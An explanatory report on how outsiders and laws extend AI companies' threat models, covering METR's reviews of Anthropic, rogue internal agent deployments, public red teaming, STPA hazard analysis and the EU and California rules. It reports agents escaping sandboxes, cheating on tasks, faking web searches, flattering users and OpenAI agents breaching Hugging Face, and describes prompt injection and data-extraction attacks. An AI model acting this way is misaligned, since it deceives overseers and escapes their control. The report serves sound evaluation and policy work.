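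Anthropic therefore had the information but did not check it carefully enough until an outsider asked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that assembling transcripts for METR in August 2026 similarly led the company to the ones its own search had missed. In both cases the outsider helped before it had analyzed anything.

The training pressure is also relevant to METR's main disagreement with the pilot report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason in writing about misaligned goals, and might recognize a test just as "instinctively". This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but METR thought it unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

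METR was also less convinced than Anthropic by the audits in which people and software had found a planted objective. The planted behaviors were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them gave little reason to think Anthropic would find something rarer or subtler.

An early version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of these, and the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. This is evidence that reviews can improve a company's argument. It also means that the public sees a report after many of its weaknesses have been fixed, and can't easily tell how good the company's own reasoning was.

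A company's list of the behaviors it monitors for can limit what an outside reviewer tests. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on MALT, METR's own collection of examples of AI misbehavior. After talking to Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the results would not be useful, because the behaviors in MALT didn't closely match the ones Anthropic was monitoring for. That was sensible if the aim was to find out whether the monitors detected what they were meant to detect, but the mismatch itself could have been worth investigating.

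METR's verification was also limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and Anthropic allowed this and asked for volunteers. By the end of its review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was consistent with the answers.

Later reviews also led to revisions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and one received on March 3, which it expected to be similar to the public version. Its next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D, based partly on a survey about how employees used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

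METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took Anthropic's planned revisions into account and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

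The May review also found a gap in the threat model. Anthropic's argument was about full automation of R&D, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before that. A company could correctly show that its model can't replace its researchers and still miss that its models are improving twice as fast. By November, METR had made that acceleration the subject of its own assessment.

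### Four companies and one question about rogue agents

METR chose the threat model for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It then asked how well such a deployment could withstand attempts to find it and shut it down.

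Each company told METR how it used and monitored AI internally, and gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. METR sorted the evidence into means (what agents can do), motive (whether they would try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months.

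An automated summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), counts 44 documented misalignment incidents in the report. This count doesn't show how often such incidents occur, because it includes only those that someone noticed and shared. METR (2026) plotted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. The summary also reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios.

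METR explicitly left out indirect undermining of human control. An agent could presumably undermine control indirectly by skewing the safety research it works on so that people trust a later model they shouldn't, without ever running where it has no permission. Rogue internal deployment was only one of the nine pathways in Anthropic's 2025 report, and several of the others look indirect, including sandbagging on safety research and poisoning training data.

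In this case, the owner's list of threats was longer than METR's. METR examined one failure in more depth, at four companies, using its own tests. An independent reviewer's scope doesn't have to be broader, and an outsider with about a month may do better to choose one neglected question than to try to cover everything. But someone who read only METR's report would know less about the routes it excluded, which it listed as "not in scope" and did not test.

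In hindsight, the question was a good one. The report came out on May 19. Within days, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board during tests, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These agents don't fully fit METR's definition, because people had started the test runs, but nobody had authorized the agents to take over a shared service or attack another company. OpenAI had taken part in METR's exercise and received a draft of the report a week before publication. Even so, the people who handled the first alerts did not understand what they were seeing, which suggests that an outside reviewer's list of failures helps little unless it reaches the staff on call.

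METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR saying so, so readers can't know whether any company left besides the four named ones that stayed. Companies could redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. In return, the companies gave up the right to approve the final report, which some earlier agreements had given them.

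METR has since looked at particular safeguards as well. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents.

### Employee-like access from October 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) adds that the METR team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

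Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Companies' control over publication |
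|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, staff interviews | Anthropic reviewed the text for confidential information and changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | Companies could withdraw silently or redact their own information, but not block the report |
| Misalignment review, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
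| R&D assessment, November 5, 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any private information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Internal tools and daily contact with staff | No veto, and redactions only in agreed categories |

Access of this kind could help outsiders find failures that nobody has listed, because someone who sits among researchers may hear about an odd result that no one thought to put in a risk report. It could also make the outsiders' list of failures more like the company's, since they will use the same tools and hear the same explanations. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

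### METR's findings on the speed of research

The November assessment considered whether AI was speeding up research without fully automating it, a possibility that METR had found missing in May. METR had access to information from August 12 to October 29, so most of the work came before the embedded team was announced.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was for well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main calculation used an index that combines many benchmarks and gave a speedup of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9,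 and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

METR thought AI was likely responsible for most of the increase by October and estimated its share at roughly 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to run, and the experiment may turn out to be useless.

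Access to the private version of the risk report made one difference that outsiders can check. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it made the speedup sound further below two than Anthropic had estimated.

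The margin mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is perhaps the clearest case of METR questioning a company's official status under its own rules, rather than only the company's argument for that status.

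### The evidence behind the redactions

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could say which conclusions depended on missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

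There is a real safety argument for the redactions, because publishing the evidence could worsen the risk under assessment if it showed competitors how to speed up AI research. They also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

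Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against that kind of reliance six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra writes that readers should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. METR's account of the Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this standard, in Cotra's view, but the November assessment did not.

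Cotra also questions the first arrangement, in which a company makes claims and an outsider checks them. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She proposes that outsiders form their own hypotheses and gather evidence on them. Their threat model would then start from what could go wrong rather than from what the company has said about it. This work requires more access than checking a document does, so the company has more opportunities to refuse or redact.

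### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No." The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges makes four objections:

- *Social ties.* METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
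- *Size.* METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a few work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands.
- *Money.* METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic.
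- *Authority.* A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can end METR's access.

The funding objection is partly speculative. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected RAND's money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. A more direct connection in the reviews themselves is that Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, used to run Coefficient Giving, which under an earlier name had funded the organization that METR grew out of. None of this shows that anyone changed a conclusion, but accountants avoid such ties because outsiders usually can't tell whether the ties have had an effect.

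Under its own criteria, Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and to be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR probably meets the equity requirement, and its refusal of cash helps with the financial one. Operational dependence is harder to rule out when the evaluators use Anthropic's laptops, offices and models. METR has acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the Frontier Risk Report.

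METR's published record is some evidence against the harshest version of Gyges's case. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to call one Anthropic report inadequate in May and another "far from adequate" in October, or to suggest that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall view of the risk in the 2025 pilot, in the May review and in both reviews of the August report. Those conclusions could have come from an independent reviewer assessing a low risk or a friendly reviewer overlooking a higher one. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle the matter either, because a 2% risk of catastrophe would usually not have led to one.

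The objection about authority is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic voluntarily gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now require an outside review of a risk report, a check that management doesn't fully control. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the trust had not asked for one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. More evaluators would ease the problem of size, and evaluators outside METR's social circle might well bring different lists.

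### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

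The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can invite outside evaluators and still have legitimate rules about what employees share with them, and an employee can break such a rule while doing useful safety work. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced its rules fairly.

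Either way, the case shows a weakness in reviews that rely on conversations with employees. Formal requests get answers to the questions an evaluator thought to ask. A failure nobody listed is more likely to come up when an employee mentions something that seemed strange, but employees who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably answer only what they are asked.

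## Public red teaming, hazard analysis and open-ended search

A chance remark from an employee is an unreliable way to learn about a failure nobody has listed. An organization can extend an owner's list more deliberately by inviting a crowd of outsiders to attack a model, working through a diagram of the whole system, or having software search for odd behavior. All three methods have found something new, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure.

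### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days, according to the organizers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). Each person had 50 minutes to try as many of the 21 challenges as they could, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong, make up an ocean, or assert that one group of people is less valuable than others.

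The organizers took these topics from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the challenge design, said it was done "in equal partnership with the LLM companies, White House, and civil society organizations". The models' owners therefore helped write the list, while the thousands of outside testers had no part in it. Each challenge got about 830 conversations on average. Ten times as many testers would have raised that to about 8,300, but a topic outside the 21 on the list would still have been tested only by accident. In the formula P(caught) = s × d × a, a crowd like this mostly raises d.

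Practical concerns narrowed the list further, as a co-organizer explains in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. A year earlier, AI Village, the group behind the event, had let people play with image generators at DEF CON. One visitor typed "good nurses" and got a sexual image. The co-organizer considers this typical of the biggest risk with such models, that they do something harmful when nobody has asked for it. But the 2023 event left out image models, because disturbing pictures affect people more than text does, and it avoided common upsetting topics. Those decisions were sensible for a hall with teenagers in it, but they also ruled out the kind of failure that the visitor had found by luck the year before, when there was no list.

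The White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) concluded from the event that outside red teaming could help identify AI risks at scale. But AI Village, one of the organizers, acknowledges in *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws".

The DEF CON 31 red teaming challenge produced a warning that developers could have used. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organizers' final report. People who posed as authorities on a subject could get models to agree with false claims, and the report warned that users might do the same by accident. This is a form of sycophancy. OpenAI was one of the eight developers involved, and in April 2025, the year after the report came out, it released the flattering version of GPT-4o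 without testing for sycophancy.

A more varied crowd doesn't change who sets the scope either. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models in English and regional languages in late 2024, but only for biased stereotypes. Variety still helps testers detect these stereotypes, since people are better at recognizing ones about their own society. At a trial run for the DEF CON event, the co-organizer lacked the cultural background to grade several entries.

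### A contest without set topics

The 2024 event let participants decide what to look for. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people examined OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A report had to concern something important, include evidence, and show that OLMo contradicted its model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it works. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, one of the winners describes the task as finding flaws that the card did not capture. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400.

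One participant, an outside policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong or made up. The institute changed the card to exclude this use. It had already excluded legal advice in other documentation that the participants hadn't seen, so the researcher had found a contradiction between two of the institute's statements. The card was still worth fixing because someone building a product on OLMo might read only the card, and lawyers using other chatbots had already filed court papers that cited invented cases.

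The reports also led the institute to a fault nobody had been looking for. OLMo ran with a separate filter meant to stop harmful answers, but the organizers had connected it so that it only prompted OLMo to try again with instructions to refuse. This setup made jailbreaks easier.

Participants could choose their own topics, but their search wasn't very broad. Most tried to get past the filter, as one would expect of hackers. The judges offered $50 for interesting single prompts and got so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying for those after the first day. They kept a $500 prize for evidence of a systematic failure. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could judge all the reports partly because the participants had such similar backgrounds.

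The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, so the model's owner decided which reports counted, as in a bug bounty. The institute also gave outsiders unusually broad scope to report flaws, because it deliberately put claims in the model card that no model could meet. A company that promised less would give outsiders fewer claims to contradict.

AI Village credits the open format with finding new failures. The two events also differed in their models, prizes and rules for evidence, so the format may not be the only reason. Afterward, the organizers worried that faulty evaluations behind a model card can give false assurance, and they planned to pay participants in their third event for finding errors in the evaluations.

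Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that public red-teaming events let people judge systems that companies have already built but not influence what gets built. They interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. One practitioner told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

### What developers, researchers and users list

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write down with harms that have happened. The developers' risks came from about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template blank. Of all the risk sections, 96% were exact copies of others.

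The researchers' risks came from an MIT repository that combines 43 earlier frameworks, and the harms came from a database of news reports. The percentages below are shares of each source's entries.

| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

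Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. "Blind spot" is a bit strong, because these figures measure emphasis, and a risk that makes up 4% of a list was still included. The news is also an imperfect standard, because journalists hear about a deepfake scam sooner than about someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot. The researchers may therefore be right to give overreliance more weight than it gets in the reported incidents. Most of these developers are not frontier companies, whose internal lists could look quite different.

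Rao and colleagues had no data on the views of the people affected. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for those views on Reddit. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million and grouped the complaints without starting from an expert list. The researchers then compared the resulting list with the 24 categories in the MIT repository. The Reddit list fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power, which people rarely encounter while using a chatbot.

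It also contained harms that the repository lacked. Some people grieved when a company discontinued their AI companion. Delivery drivers complained about algorithms that set their pay unpredictably, and office workers complained about employers who adopted AI tools too early. Other posts gave detail about known risks. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another described a coding agent that tried to fix an installation error by running a malicious command hidden in the error message.

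The list has weaknesses. In a check of 100 posts, only about 70% of those the model had accepted concerned AI harms. The researchers also ranked complaints by how many posts mentioned them and dropped more than half before building the categories, so a rare but terrible failure could easily have been lost. The public supplied the complaints, but a model owner's staff decided how to group them, using the company's own software. Four of the five authors work at Google, the fifth did the research there, and Google's Gemini did the sorting.

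People can also report only the failures they notice. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the public may lack the words and knowledge to report AI failures.

### A hazard analysis of an email assistant

Hazard analysis is meant to find failures before they cause harm, whereas complaints arrive afterward. Singh and colleagues think AI testers could learn from safety engineering, where hazard analysis is routine. One well-known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for complex systems such as aircraft. It treats accidents as failures of control, so it can find dangers in a system even when every part works as designed.

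Suppose the clinic wants to analyze an assistant that reads and sends email for its receptionist.

1. *Losses.* The analysts first agree on what must not happen. Here, a stranger learns a patient's medical details, or a patient misses care. Majumdar and colleagues recommend something similar for red teams, which is to have everyone with a stake in a system state what it must never be allowed to do.
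2. *Hazards.* These are conditions that could lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One is that the assistant sends records to an address that doesn't belong to the patient.
3. *Control structure.* The analysts draw who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. The clinic's manager sets permissions, the receptionist gives the assistant instructions, and the assistant tells the mail server what to send. The receptionist sees a short summary of each message.
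4. *Unsafe actions.* For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe in four standard ways.
5. *Causal scenarios.* They then ask what could bring about each unsafe action.

For the command "send", the fourth step might produce this:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't give it | A patient never hears that an appointment has moved |
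| The assistant gives it when it shouldn't | Test results go to a stranger |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant confirms a new time before the doctor has agreed |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A mailing about a canceled clinic day stops halfway through |

A security team would probably have thought of the second row and assumed an attacker caused it. The fifth step also reveals other causes. A stranger's email may contain hidden instructions, the patient's file may list an old address, two patients may share a name, or the receptionist may approve the message because the summary leaves out the recipient. A filter for malicious instructions would stop only the first. A rule that records may go only to a verified address in the patient's file would deal with most of the causes, and the clinic can test that rule directly.

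The method takes a lot of work. If a system has five controllers that can each give six commands, and each command can be unsafe in four ways, analysts have 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations to consider before they start on the causes.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier safety argument by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, which claimed that a hypothetical agent inside an AI company would not exfiltrate sensitive data. Mylius listed unsafe control actions, worked out the causes of some of them, and identified causal factors that a less structured approach could miss. This is modest evidence for the method, because the agent was hypothetical and nobody could test whether the extra causes mattered. The analysis also started from someone else's threat model, so it is stronger evidence that STPA can add to an existing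 threat model than that it can replace one.

The analysts' choices limit what STPA can find. If OpenAI had analyzed GPT-4o with STPA and listed only losses caused by malicious users, it would have missed the model's flattery. A diagram of OpenAI's hacking tests might have drawn attention to the shared software service, since it connected the sandboxes to the internet. But a diagram based on the intended design would not have included the message board, because the agents made it themselves.

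### Microsoft's case for knowing the product

An accurate diagram requires someone who knows the system, usually its owner. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this knowledge in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Their team at Microsoft starts with the harm a product could do and works backward to how someone might cause it. The team describes each threat by the system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. The actor may be an ordinary user who means no harm.

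Knowing what a product can do saves testers effort. Attackers sometimes disguise instructions in base64, a code that represents data as ordinary characters. A large model may decode and follow them, but a small one may be unable to decode them, so testing a small model this way is probably pointless. Where the product will be used also matters, because a model that helps write stories can do much less damage than the same model summarizing patients' records.

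Insiders can also follow an attack through several parts of a product. In one operation that testing only the model would have missed, the team used prompts in a less common language to find the names of internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

Owners can also add to their own lists. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms people already know about, so their team explores what new abilities might make possible. For example, it connected a persuasive model to speech software to test whether the combined system could run a phone scam from start to finish.

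This is a company's account of its own work, with examples that it selected, and it can't show what the team missed. One example invites a comparison. To explain its method, the team describes an assistant that summarizes email. A scammer hides instructions in a message, the assistant shows the user a malicious link, and the user may click on it. The paper appeared in January 2025, the same month that Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, which worked without a click. Microsoft's red team had the right product, the right attacker and most of the route. (The example was only an illustration, so the team may well have considered attacks without a click elsewhere.)

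Scale AI, which built the testing platform for the 2023 DEF CON event, also wants red teams to focus on realistic threats to particular products. It recommends testing each product against its own safety specification. This would make tests more relevant but give product owners more control over what gets tested, because they usually write the specification.

### Automated search and its judging criteria

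Developers now use AI models to look for behavior that nobody has specified, because people can read only so many conversations. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model starts from a short description of a situation, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A second model then scores the conversation on a list of qualities such as deception, and people read the worst cases.

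Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting descriptions. Some results were odd enough that a person might not have thought to test for them. When given the chance to report wrongdoing by a fictional employer, models sometimes reported harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. A test limited to serious crimes would have missed this.

The search is open-ended only within the situations that someone has described. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a ready-made set of situations can also draw an auditor's attention away from other failures.

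OpenAI tests new models by replaying past ChatGPT conversations instead of inventing situations. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A bug had rewarded the model during training for superficial use of web tools. This was the model's most common form of deception in real use, and it's hard to imagine anyone listing it beforehand as a failure to test for.

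Real conversations also have gaps, because they show what people asked an older model to do and may not include the ways people will use a more capable one.

Rare failures are a problem for any automated search, because even a good judge will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of 100,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 9 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen flagged conversations has about a 60% chance of seeing a real case. These rates are hypothetical, but Anthropic's auditing agent had a similar problem with the planted saboteurs.

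Someone also has to write the judge's criteria. OpenAI could discover the calculator habit without having listed it because it was already looking for "deception". A criterion that broad can catch cases nobody has imagined, but only if the judge classifies them as deception. Petri is public, so a hospital or a consumer group could write its own situations and criteria for it. To apply those criteria to OpenAI's private conversations, they would need OpenAI to run the test.

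## Laws and audit proposals that decide which risks count

A legislature can require a test that a hospital can only ask OpenAI to run. To do that, it has to define the risks, and its definition becomes part of the threat model of every company the law covers. The main examples so far are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They differ in who names the risks, who may add to them, who tests and who sees the results.

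### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The Act's obligations were in force by September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter requires companies to work out how each systemic risk could come about. It calls this "risk modelling", and its glossary gives "threat modelling" as a common synonym.

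The drafters named four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

A signatory to the Code must also look for other risks. It starts from five broad types, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights, and draws on a dozen examples, including privacy, public mental health and animal welfare. It must consider past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The Code also suggests interviews and consultations with ordinary people.

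The company then decides which candidates are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at least as strong as those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. Outsiders can suggest a risk, but the company decides whether to add it. It must explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, which could object. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, but only as part of evaluating a risk the company has already identified.

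Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. They can't depend on the company for funding, operations or management, so an evaluator that uses a company's offices and laptops, as METR's team does at Anthropic, might not qualify. Under one of two exceptions, a company may go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

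The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially. A company won't foresee an unlisted failure it hasn't thought of, so its own omission helps exempt the model from outside testing. The flattering update to GPT-4o might have met the first two conditions, since it changed the model's personality more than its abilities. OpenAI would have had more trouble honestly claiming to meet the third, because its testers had noticed that something was off.

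The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version first. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it counts as similarly safe. The company can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

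### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

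- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition specifies the harm and how it could happen, but leaves companies to choose the test conditions and the passing standard. Each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them. The framework must also describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for what those assessors test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards and simply required developers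 to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

Companies may test for more risks than the law lists, but only the legislature can add to the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are still current, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

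The public sees summaries of the assessments, but companies may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from them. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the confidential summaries.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California already required large developers to describe how they managed catastrophic risks from models they used internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The state had therefore listed something close to this failure, but a company's published description of its approach doesn't show that its sandbox will contain its models.

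OpenAI may not have had to report the breach to California either. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A loss of control now counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU Code is broader because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

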